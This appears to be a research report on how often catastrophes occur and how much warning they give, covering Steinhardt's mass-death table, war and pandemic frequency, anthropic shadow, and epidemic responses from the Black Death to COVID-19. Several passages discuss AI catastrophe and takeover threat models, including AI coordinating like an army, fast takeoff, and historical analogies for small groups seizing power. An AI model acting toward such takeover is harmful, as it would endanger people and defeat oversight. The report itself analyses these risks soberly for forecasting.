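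The 81 years without a strict catastrophe are weaker evidence of a safer world than they seem. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of a gap that long is about 20 percent. The table also has three longer gaps since 1500, from 1548 to 1630, 1632 to 1769, and 1793 to 1876. And because Steinhardt measures deaths as a share of humanity, the number of deaths needed to qualify rises as the population grows. World War II killed 70 million people by his figures, but the same toll today would be less than 0.9 percent of the population, too small to make the list.

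Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether war has declined, using battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of these wars have a heavy tail: very large wars are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve implies. Among the larger wars, one ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset illustrates heavy tails by imagining that Americans' heights followed such a distribution, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them all in a line would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

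Large wars, which Clauset defines as having at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every six years from 1823 to 1939 and about every thirteen years from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62 percent included a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar pattern would have to last roughly another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. If the risk has not changed, there is a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as World War II.

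*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) notes that other researchers find a downward trend, though its own analysis of unadjusted war sizes finds none. Clauset doesn't rule out a modest improvement. His result doesn't apply to famines, whose decline has a plausible explanation. A forecaster could reasonably lower the old rate for famines and leave the rate for wars about the same.

### What the killers had in common

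Steinhardt also looks at what causes catastrophes, using the extinction of other species as additional evidence. He sorts the main causes into three groups: natural events on a regional or global scale, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power. He reasons that anything that harms much of the world must either start large or be able to spread. Causes often combine. Hunger had weakened many Europeans before the Black Death arrived, and many of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion came from drought, famine and disease.

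New technology is not on the list. Steinhardt argues that being a technology should not by itself raise a forecast far above the base rate, because none of the many technologies people have invented has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. AI worries him because it shares two of the drivers: it can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a pathogen does, and it could act as a coordinated group, as an army or a state does. Developers might train it to coordinate in far larger numbers than the groups of about 150 that he thinks evolution prepared humans for. He also thinks job losses from AI could cause political unrest. He grants that AI might reduce famine and increase prosperity, but points out that many technologies have such benefits and almost none can replicate, adapt and coordinate.

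Steinhardt's fitted rule gives a 5 percent chance that some event will kill at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He added 10 percentage points for AI, bringing the total to 15 percent. The addition implies a risk from AI alone of about 0.4 percent a year, twice his rate for all the historical causes together.

History therefore contributes only a third of the estimate. Replacing the fitted rate with the direct count would lower the total from 15 percent to 12.5, so the disputes over ancient death tolls hardly affect it. The other 10 points rest on a qualitative argument, and Steinhardt promised a fuller justification in his next post. In *Forecasting AI (Overview)* (2023) he had planned a post with a complete estimate of the risk by 2050, but his LessWrong account, jsteinhardt, lists posts up to March 2025 without it. The 15 percent is his judgement from December 2023, and AI has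 changed so much since then that he may no longer hold it.

The argument from shared drivers also has a gap, because Steinhardt began with catastrophes and looked for their causes. Estimating the danger from AI requires beginning with the causes and finding how often they led to catastrophe. Pathogens and organized groups caused most of the catastrophes in the table, but very few pathogens or organized groups have killed anything like 1 percent of humanity. Computer worms have copied themselves across the world for decades without causing mass deaths. Steinhardt could reply that worms adapt poorly and that AI is dangerous because of its combination of traits. That may be right, but it leaves very few past cases from which to calculate a rate.

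### Short events and sudden ones

Even a perfect version of the list would not give the rate of shocks that left no time to adapt. Steinhardt's threshold is a share of all humanity, so it can miss the destruction of a whole society. In 1500, when the world had about 500 million people, a disaster could have killed everyone in a country of four million without reaching 1 percent.

The larger problem is that "under a decade" measures how long people went on dying. That limits how long the onset could have taken, but not how much warning came before it. In Steinhardt's list, events therefore count as equally fast even when their warning times differed. World War II lasted six years, but Germany had been rearming openly since 1935. A famine usually gives some notice, because crops fail before stores run out. The people of Mexico, by contrast, had no experience of smallpox when it reached them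 in 1519.

The ten-year limit also excludes long events that may have contained sudden ones. Steinhardt's working notes list the Mongol conquests as killing 9.3 percent of humanity over two centuries, and include a guess that the worst five years alone killed more than 1 percent. The transition from the Ming to the Qing dynasty, which killed 4.7 percent between 1618 and 1683, is also missing, though a city in an army's path might have had only days to prepare.

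One of the working tables allows a rough comparison with the slow view. If the Taiping Rebellion is counted once, the table has 27 events that killed about 1 percent of humanity or more, and 18 of them (two-thirds) were over within a decade. So mass deaths have usually been much quicker than the decline of empires. But the share of events that left no time to adapt could be higher or lower than two-thirds, and finding it would require dating the first usable warning of each event.

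## The view that past rates say little about a new kind of cause

Both the slow view and the mass-death view assume that the next shock will resemble those on record. Critics argue that a new kind of cause makes old frequencies obsolete, that forecasters can get almost any base rate by their choice of reference class, and that the historical record omits the worst shocks because nobody survives to describe them. Steinhardt partly agrees, since he bases most of his estimate on the properties of AI rather than on counts of past shocks.

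### New tools and old frequencies

Until August 1945, nobody could destroy a city in a second. Armies had burned many cities, but they had to march there first, and the inhabitants could often see them coming. A list of sieges records what people could do with the weapons of their time, so a longer list would not have helped anyone in 1944 predict how fast a city could be destroyed a year later. On this argument, the centuries Rome took to decline are an equally poor guide to how fast an AI transition could happen.

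Base rates can still help by showing exactly what is new. A forecaster in 1946 could have split the danger into two parts:

expected harm per year = wars per year × harm per war.

Nuclear weapons changed how destructive a war could be, but the record of how often states fight remained the best guide to how often wars would start. Clauset's count of large wars is one such record. The two are not fully independent, because fear of nuclear weapons may have made great powers less willing to fight.

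The time available can be split in a similar way. A new cause might cut warning time and onset time to almost nothing. But response time depends largely on how long people take to agree on a measure, pay for it and carry it out, and they would mostly be working through the same institutions as before. The years it took to build a tsunami warning system for the Indian Ocean are therefore some evidence about how long a safeguard against AI would take, although a wave is nothing like an AI system. (If AI also helped people respond faster, the old response times would be too long.)

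### Reference class tennis

A forecaster could class advanced AI as an invention, a species, a state or a weapon. Very few inventions have caused a catastrophe, but the arrival of human beings was a disaster for many other large animals. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used many such classes and got priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

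In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments over which class of past events to compare a new one with. His example is a dispute about whether AI could improve itself and transform the world very quickly. One participant classed this idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the few occasions when growth became much faster, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky himself would compare it to the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. He complains that, whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along.

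Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years under farming, and that a purely industrial economy would double every 6.3 years, a pace the world has not yet reached. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports these estimates in *Superintelligence* (2014). They imply that farming sped up growth by a factor of about 246, and industry by a further factor of 144. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

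Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, which predicts from how similar past cases turned out, where it has proved reliable, as with students predicting when they will finish their homework. If a student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, there is little reason to trust a plan to finish the next one 8 days early. The method works here because the new assignment is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Farming and animal brains have much less in common with each other, let alone with AI. Yudkowsky also suspects that people often choose which past cases to compare to fit a conclusion they already hold, then appeal to the outside view to end the argument. He prefers to reason from causes, even if that yields only weak, vague predictions.

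Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the discussion. He sees the outside and inside views as a continuum, from relying on surface features whose value is widely known to using longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing the concepts each side relies on, including how well earlier forecasters had done with them. That seems a fair test, and reasoning from causes must pass it too.

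The choice of class matters more when reasonable classes give very different risks. If three equally plausible classes give 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the average is 3.7 percent, and most of it comes from the highest figure. To get below 1 percent, a forecaster would need a reason to give the 10 percent class a weight of less than 5 percent, with the other two sharing the rest equally. Evidence about which class fits best could also move the forecast a long way in either direction.

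This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because the average depends on which classes people thought to include. Some of the spread also comes from comparing different things. Species that died out after humans arrived are evidence about extinction, and Hanson's growth rates are evidence about speed, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

### No precedent outside myth and religion

Bostrom distinguishes three speeds at which machines might go from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes from an online reading group on his book, a slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he grants that the base rate for either is zero, since a change of that speed and size "lacks precedent outside myth and religion".

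A base rate of zero does not mean a probability of zero. A standard rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, is that after *n* cases in which something has never happened, the chance that it happens in the next case is

1 / (*n* + 2).

If the past cases are Hanson's four great changes in growth (animal brains, human beings, farming and industry), the chance is 1 in 6. If they are a thousand important inventions, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. So Bostrom's count of zero is strong evidence only if the class of past cases is large, and forecasters still have to decide which class to use.

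A more useful question is how often explosive change followed when people had good reasons to expect it. Bostrom's reasons start from a simple relation:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving.

He expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, because success will attract investment, and to rise faster still after "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Difficulty might fall at the same time, since developers could buy more hardware and the system could quickly read everything on the internet. If no earlier technology showed this combination, the lack of past explosions is nearly irrelevant. But if people have often seen these signs and no explosion followed, they should be slower to expect one this time.

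In at least one earlier case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. Hanson has asked why the argument for an explosion should not apply to such tools. *Superintelligence 6* suggests an answer, with Google as an example. If the company made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their time searching, they would save only 0.05 percent of their working time, so the next improvement would come barely any sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10 percent improvement might make the company almost 10 percent more productive. Much therefore depends on how much AI research AI can do.

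The notes also question how much easier improvement would become at human level, because developers would probably have exploited cheap hardware and online text already. This was correct for text, since companies trained language models on much of the web long before the models could match people at most work. But nobody has a full list of the technologies that informed people once expected to take off in this way, so we can only guess how often such expectations came true.

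### When nobody survives to keep the record

Observer selection is the bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Suppose that, over one age, each of 1,000 planets like Earth has a 50 percent chance of a volcanic eruption so large that life has only a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Afterward, 500 planets have had no eruption, 50 have had one and survived, and 450 are dead. Geologists on the 550 living planets would find an eruption on only 50 of them and conclude that the chance is 1 in 11, which understates the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

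More generally, if *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the share of survivors who find an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *Q* is zero, survivors never find an eruption in their past, however common eruptions are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used these odds in a 2010 paper and called the histories that nobody could live to observe the "anthropic shadow". They concluded that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly wipe out humanity, as the philosopher Teruji Thomas recounts in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024).

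The bias is much weaker for most of the shocks in this report, since even the Black Death left many people alive to record it. But the bias could make the whole record unreliable as evidence about the risk of human extinction.

### A limit on natural extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural risk of extinction could be, excluding causes that people create, such as nuclear weapons. As with states whose hazard never changes, if the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*).

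*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, and a longer record of survival puts a tighter limit on the yearly risk of extinction. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the team could rule out higher risks with near certainty. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, which makes higher risks unlikely but not absurd.

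| Record of survival | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Steinhardt's fitted rule implies a rate of one extinction every 5,000 years. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−40), or less than one in a hundred million billion.

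Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether observer selection could have misled them. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so any species able to study its past will find that it has already survived a long time. They modeled this development in four ways: as a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and a process that takes a fixed number of years.

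If science requires a single lucky step, the bias is small even if science normally takes billions of years to appear. The one-in-a-million limit rises by a factor of about 1.2, and the looser limit by less than 2. If science typically took a million years to develop but species typically died out after a thousand, the few species that developed science would do so unusually early, after about a thousand years, and their scientists would find that their species had a short past. Human scientists find that our species has a long past, which is evidence that the risk of extinction was low.

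The limit does not hold under the fixed-time model. If science always takes 195,000 years, every species that studies its past will find at least that much history, so only the last 5,000 years are a real test. The other models have nearly the same problem if they make early science almost impossible. The team considers such certainty about timing implausible, because chance affects nearly every biological and cultural process. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is evidence that the timing could vary, though making art is very different from dating fossils.

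Other species provide a check, since their extinction would not have stopped humans from studying them. The highest typical rate the team cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are well within the limits for modern humans.

### Does the shadow exist?

Thomas argues that the correction for observer selection was unnecessary, because a species' survival is evidence that its world is safe. Species that survive on dangerous planets have records that show misleadingly few catastrophes, but very few species survive on such planets.

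Suppose 100,000 volcanic planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption per age, and another 100,000 have a 1 in 11 chance. After eleven ages, about 54 planets in the dangerous group will still have life and exactly one eruption on record, compared with about 3,855 in the mild group. A geologist who finds one eruption in eleven ages is therefore 72 times as likely to live on a mild planet as on a dangerous one. An immortal observer with the same record would get the same ratio, because the chance of surviving that one eruption is 10 percent in both groups. The earlier factor of 5.5 came from predicting what survivors would see given a known risk, whereas geologists have to infer the risk from what they see.

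Thomas compares this to research on diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little from finding that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. Humanity's position is not exactly like either case, so to show which lesson applies, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety and knows everything the Earthlings know about its history. The Martian and the Earthlings have the same evidence about volcanoes, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

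Applied to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, this argument restores the original limit even in the fixed-time model. Their correction takes it for granted that humans survived long enough to do science, but that survival is part of the evidence. Once it is included, the likelihood of the evidence is

(chance that science has developed by now) × e^(−*μt*).

The first factor does not depend on the natural risk of extinction, so it cannot change which values of *μ* fit best. Thomas acknowledges that his case depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. But Thomas and the team agree that the long human past is good evidence of a low natural risk, so anyone who disputes this would have to reject both Thomas's reasoning and the team's doubts about the fixed-time model.

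The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the human past, so it doesn't limit the risk from AI. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, for a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by more than 14 to 870, depending on which limit on the old risk is used. They also consider the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit.

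### What a list of disasters can show

Some writers answer the claim that AI has no precedent by collecting analogies. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* takes thirteen ways AI far more capable than people could go wrong and matches each with cases from history, technology and nature. For example, Pizarro took control of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards. A Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help defeat a rebellion, and they stayed to rule China. Governments have rescued dangerous banks because letting them fail looked worse.

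Such cases can show that a failure is possible. Pizarro's conquest, for example, is evidence against the claim that a small group could never take over a much larger society. But Miller chose the cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often this kind of failure happens. Twenty successful takeovers would be alarming out of forty attempts, but much less so out of two thousand. The Spanish expedition that Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528 also had a few hundred men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

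When a reader pointed out that the article left out successes, Miller agreed that including successful defenses would have made it stronger. A fuller count would also have to separate fast failures from slow ones, since Miller's examples include Harvard's centuries-long drift away from its founders' aim of training Puritan ministers.

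## How much warning epidemics gave

Fast and slow failures are easier to count for epidemics than for most other disasters, because letters, port records and government orders often show both when people first heard of a disease and when it arrived. The Black Death, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 each reached some places without warning and others months or years after people there had first heard of the disease.

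### The Black Death

The earliest outbreak that geneticists have tied to the Black Death struck communities near Lake Issyk-Kul, in present-day Kyrgyzstan, in 1338 and 1339. About seven years later plague reached Tana, a Venetian trading colony near the Sea of Azov, according to Medieval.eu's *Embargoes and Grain Exports*, which summarizes research by the historian Hannah Barker. The plague then took from spring 1346 to autumn 1347 to cross the Black Sea to Constantinople.

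After that the plague moved faster. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* dates its arrival in Byzantine lands to August or September 1347, in Sicily to October and in southern France to November. *The final plague outbreak in Scotland 1644–1649* puts the plague in southern England by early May 1348, though other accounts give June. Bergen's outbreak began in the second half of August 1349, according to Benedictow (2006), in *Svartedauen i Norge*.

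| Place | Plague arrived | Months after Byzantine lands |
|---|---|---|
| Sicily | October 1347 | 1–2 |
| Southern France | November 1347 | 2–3 |
| Florence | March 1348 | 6–7 |
| Southern England | May or June 1348 | 8–10 |
| York | May 1349 | 20–21 |
| Bergen, Norway | August 1349 | 23–24 |
| Pskov, Russia | Spring 1352 | About 55 |

The right-hand column shows roughly the most warning each place could have had from the Mediterranean outbreak. News traveled by the same roads and ships as the disease, so the actual warning was shorter, but in the north it was still many months. By July 1348, some ten months before plague reached York, Archbishop William Zouche considered the danger to England public knowledge. He ordered processions every Wednesday and Friday and a daily prayer at mass, and took 40 days off the penance of anyone who joined in (*Letter from William Zouche, Archbishop of York,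 to his official at York*).

Italian cities responded to the Black Death with sanitation as well as prayer. In Boling's *The Black Death in Florence, Translated from the Italian of Boccacio*, the writer Giovanni Boccaccio recalls that Florence cleared away filth and barred sick people from entering, but these measures failed. Pistoia, less than 30 kilometers away, issued a long list of rules on 2 May 1348, translated in Goldberg's *Health Ordinances in a Time of Mortality* (2020). The city banned travel to and from Pisa and Lucca and imports of used cloth. It also required nailed coffins and graves about six feet deep, and ordered tanners to work outside the walls so that the stench would not harm anyone.

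Three weeks later Pistoia dropped the travel ban. Historians disagree about whether plague had already arrived when the council imposed it, but Goldberg thinks the outbreak probably still looked foreign and containable on 2 May. Some of the rules were partly right, since cloth can carry fleas and keeping travelers out later became central to Europe's defense. But Pistoia's council blamed bad air and Zouche blamed sin, so neither had a good way to tell which measures were worth keeping.

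Medicine could do nothing against plague, so the only real protection was to avoid infected people and goods. Cities took at least thirty years to organize this after plague reached Europe in 1347. Dubrovnik introduced the first quarantine in 1377, and Venice opened the first permanent plague hospital in 1423 (Tognotti 2013, *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*). York had ten months of warning and Pskov at most four and a half years, far less time than cities needed.

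The officials who developed quarantine still believed that bad air caused plague. Venice made ships' captains speak to the health magistrate through a window to keep out "pestilential air", which also protected him from their coughs. The usual forty days of isolation happened to be long enough for infected fleas to die. So cities could hold plague off without understanding it, but they needed repeated epidemics to find out what worked. Even then, some infections got through, and outbreaks continued for another 350 years.

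### The grain that carried the plague

In the 1340s, the nearest thing to an effective countermeasure against plague was a pair of trade embargoes imposed for other reasons. Venice and Genoa were in conflict with the Golden Horde, the Mongol state north of the Black Sea, and in 1346 each side had an embargo on the other's trade. People still crossed the Black Sea that year, but grain and the rats and fleas that lived in it did not. Barker argues that this is why plague took more than a year to reach Constantinople.

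Hunger helped end the embargo, and in December 2025 the historian Martin Bauch and the environmental scientist Ulf Büntgen traced that hunger to one or more volcanic eruptions around 1345. Trees in the Spanish Pyrenees formed "blue rings", a mark of unusually cold and wet summers, in 1345, 1346 and 1347, according to the University of Cambridge's *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events*. Three such summers in a row are very rare, though single ones are common. Writers of the time also noted constant cloud and dark lunar eclipses, both of which suggest volcanic haze. Ice cores from Antarctica and Greenland contain sulfur from about the same date, and Nature Asia's *Volcanic activity may have brought the Black Death to medieval Europe* (2025) says the volcano was probably in the tropics.

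Harvests failed at the same time in Spain, southern France, much of Italy, Egypt and the Levant, so the Italian ports could not simply buy grain from their neighbors. They made a truce with the Golden Horde and shipped in large amounts of grain in 1347. They could respond quickly because their trade network was already more than a century old. According to Venetian sources, the grain saved people from starvation.

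The grain imports probably also brought the plague. Bauch and Büntgen infer this because outbreaks followed the arrival of grain ships from port to port. Milan and Rome, which did not need to import grain, probably escaped. The importing cities had adapted to the famine in time, but in doing so they let in a far worse shock. Anyone counting shocks as independent events would record a success against famine and a failure against plague, and miss that the response to the famine led to the plague.

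The eruption is the most recent addition to this explanation and the easiest to overstate. Barker had already connected plague to the grain trade, and *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* had tied the demand for grain to cold, wet weather. In *A Volcano Caused the Black Death?*, the medieval historians Perry and Gabriele (2025) answer "Not really, but sort of." They quote the plague historian Monica Green, who thinks the eruption helps explain when the epidemic happened, but that the epidemic also needed rodents and insects that already carried the disease. Science News' *A volcanic eruption might have helped bring the Black Plague to Europe* notes that plague might have reached Italy by ship eventually anyway. A few years' delay would have saved few lives if cities had used the time for processions.

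### Influenza in 1918

The 1918 influenza came in three waves. The first spread in the spring and was fairly mild. The second began in late August and caused most of the deaths. *Mortality Risk Factors for Pandemic Influenza on New Zealand Troop Ship, 1918* describes a ship whose passengers caught influenza in Sierra Leone. "Severe and epidemic" illness appeared aboard on 26 August. A third wave followed in early 1919.

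The first two waves were about five months apart, but the spring wave gave people little reason to expect the disease to return in a deadlier form. Scientists could not have used those months to make a vaccine against the influenza virus, because most blamed a bacterium and researchers did not identify the virus until 1933. Australia heard about the pandemic from Europe before it arrived and used the time to make a vaccine from common respiratory bacteria, which it gave to more than 400,000 people. Shanks (2018), in *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, thinks this vaccine may have done some good, though nothing in it acted specifically on the virus.

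Quarantine required no laboratory, and two neighboring South Pacific colonies, Western Samoa under New Zealand and American Samoa under the United States, show how much difference it could make. The steamer *Talune* arrived from Auckland at Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, on 7 November 1918 (some accounts say the 4th). The port officer did not know that Auckland had a severe epidemic and let passengers ashore, including six seriously ill people, according to NZHistory's *Influenza hits Samoa*. Within a week influenza was epidemic on the main island. An official report reposted by FluTrackers lists 7,542 deaths among 30,738 people by the end of the year, about a quarter of the population. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) gives a range of 19 to 22 percent.

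American Samoa held every arriving ship for five days, and nobody there died of influenza. It had more warning than Western Samoa. The American governor, Poyer, imposed his quarantine on 20 or 23 November, about two weeks after the *Talune* docked, to keep out the disease that was killing people in Apia. Quarantine was also easier for him because, as the historian McLane points out, few ships called at American Samoa and it had no community of traders to object.

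Apia could still have had a warning in time. A commission of inquiry found that New Zealand had made influenza a notifiable disease on 6 November but had sent no radio message to Samoa, according to its report in the National Library of New Zealand. The captain of the *Talune* also did not mention that two ports in Fiji had quarantined his ship on the way. As in Sri Lanka in 2004, people elsewhere had the information and did not pass it on. A message on 6 November might have been enough, because Apia's port officer needed only to keep the passengers aboard, whereas Sri Lanka would have had to organize an evacuation.

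Once influenza came ashore, there were a few weeks to respond. Western Samoa called for help in mid-November, and an Australian relief ship loaded in record time, but the epidemic was already waning when the ship reached Apia on 3 December. American Samoa had offered medical help much sooner, but Western Samoa's administrator, Robert Logan, turned it down, according to NZHistory.

McLeod and colleagues compared eleven places in the South Pacific. They called a quarantine strict if officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them land, and partial if people without symptoms could land immediately.

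| Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Strict | American Samoa 0; Tasmania 0.8; mainland Australia 2.4; New Caledonia under 10 |
| Partial | Fiji 52; Tahiti 190 |
| None | New Zealand 7.4; Guam 45; Nauru 160; Western Samoa 220 |

(The table leaves out Tonga, which had no border control, because the study's figure of 840 looks like a misprint.)

New Zealand had no systematic border control but lost fewer than 8 people per thousand, so quarantine explains only part of these gaps. McLeod and colleagues suggest that prior immunity, poverty and crowding also mattered, but they lacked the data to separate their effects. The comparison between the Samoas is more convincing because their populations were similar. Delay also seems to have helped places the disease eventually reached. Tasmania kept it out until August 1919, and its chief health officer described a milder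 infection than the mainland's.

Quarantine failed in most of the world in 1918. *Back to the Future* explains that countries often imposed it after the virus had arrived, or let in infected people who had no symptoms yet. An island with few ships could close its borders in a day, but this was nearly impossible for a country at war, with soldiers constantly on the move.

Vaccines also arrived after the virus had spread in later influenza pandemics. In February 1957 an international surveillance network detected a new strain in China. Tognotti reports that Western countries had developed vaccines by the time schools reopened, but that these were not yet available when the virus spread. In 2009, according to Shanks, the vaccine was not ready until the pandemic was largely over in the United States, partly because the strain chosen for it grew slowly in hens' eggs.

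### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. Scientists responded faster than they had to any earlier epidemic.

| Event | Date | Days after first report |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 11 |
| China locks down Wuhan | 23 January 2020 | 23 |
| World Health Organization declares an international emergency | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
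| Italy announces a national lockdown | 9 March 2020 | 69 |
| First volunteer receives a trial vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 76 |
| Britain announces a national lockdown | 23 March 2020 | 83 |
| Britain gives the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial | 8 December 2020 | 343 |

Wuhan had almost no warning, because the virus was already spreading there when officials reported it. Italy found its first large local outbreak on 21 February 2020, 52 days after that report. Worldwide, reported deaths peaked in late January 2021, about seven weeks after Britain gave its first vaccine dose, and very few people had been vaccinated by then. So even a vaccine made in under a year came too late for most of the people who died in the first year, though it prevented many later deaths.

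Older public health measures were quicker than vaccines. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) credits much of the success of the best-performing countries, such as Japan, to acting early, isolating the sick, quarantining their contacts and supporting both groups. Detailed models suggest that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths if the virus had spread unchecked. Italy's 52 days of warning were probably enough to prepare for testing and isolation, but far too few to make a vaccine.

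The same measures had stopped SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, in 2003. Tognotti attributes that success partly to SARS being less infectious than influenza and taking longer to make people ill, which gave health workers time to find and isolate patients' contacts. COVID-19 would have been harder to contain even if governments had responded as quickly, because many people spread the virus before they felt sick.

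### How often epidemics this intense occur

For a rate, the best starting point is Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, who gathered records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They ranked them by intensity, the share of humanity that an epidemic killed per year:

intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population at the start).

The 1918 pandemic killed an estimated 32 million people over three years, in a world of under two billion, or about 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

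Most epidemics were tiny by comparison. In 244 of the 395, or 62 percent, the intensity was below 0.001 per thousand per year, which today would mean about 8,000 deaths a year. (This includes 105 epidemics with no recorded death toll, which the team assumed were small.) For the other 38 percent, intensity followed a heavy-tailed curve. The chance that an epidemic reaches intensity *i*, in deaths per thousand per year, is

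*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40).

For the 1918 intensity, the term in square brackets is about 707. Raising that to the power −1/1.40 gives 0.0092, and multiplying by 0.38 gives 0.0035. So about 0.35 percent of epidemics, or one in 285, are at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic. At high intensities, epidemics at least ten times as intense are only about five times as rare.

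The yearly risk also depends on how many epidemics begin. From 2000 to 2019 the world had roughly 0.7 a year, so the chance of one as intense as 1918 was about

0.7 × 0.0035 = 0.0025 per year,

or once in 400 years. Around 1918 the same calculation gives once in 91 years. The curve had not changed, but the record has about three epidemics a year for that period instead of 0.7. Marani and colleagues warn that the rate could rise again as people disturb more animal habitats. If it tripled, an epidemic like 1918 would come about every 127 years.

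The estimate of 400 years has a 95 percent range of 332 to 489 years. That range allows for errors of up to 50 percent in the historical records, but not for modern epidemics following a different curve. The team excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Because those were hard to identify, they fitted the curve only to epidemics that began in 1945 or earlier. The estimate therefore combines a modern count of outbreaks with a curve from before modern medicine. If doctors could now save many of the people who would have died in 1918, an epidemic that reaches the 1918 death rate should be rarer than once in 400 years.

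Leaving out epidemics that are still active has the opposite effect. HIV/AIDS has killed more than 40 million people since the early 1980s, but those deaths are spread over more than four decades, so its intensity is only about 0.2 deaths per thousand people per year. Including it would make moderately intense epidemics look more common without adding another epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu. The dataset also starts in 1600, so it omits the Black Death and the epidemics that followed the first European contact with Mexico.

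Marani and colleagues estimated COVID-19's intensity from reported deaths at 0.33, and an epidemic that intense should recur about every 59 years. They also tried eight times that intensity, to represent a virus spreading without lockdowns or quarantine, and got a recurrence time of 209 years. A person who lives to 100 would have a 38 percent chance of experiencing an epidemic of this higher intensity.

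Newer estimates are higher. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues used computer simulations of outbreaks instead of extrapolating from past ones. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), they put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year, or once in 33 to 50 years. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports that the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 25 million people is 23 percent within ten years and 48 percent within 25, both of which imply about 2.6 percent a year.

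The gap between the two methods is wider than it looks, because they count COVID-19 deaths differently. Twenty-five million deaths over three years would be an intensity of about 1 death per thousand people per year, three times the figure Marani and colleagues used. Their formula implies that such an epidemic should come only about once a century. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critique from a research project at the University of Leeds, argues that the simulations do not properly account for better detection, which makes outbreaks look more common, or for better medicine, which makes them less deadly. A yearly chance of 1 to 3 percent for such an epidemic seems reasonable for now. According to *Pandemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from the United Nations Foundation and the National Academy of Medicine, the world still has no systematic way to assess how this risk is changing.

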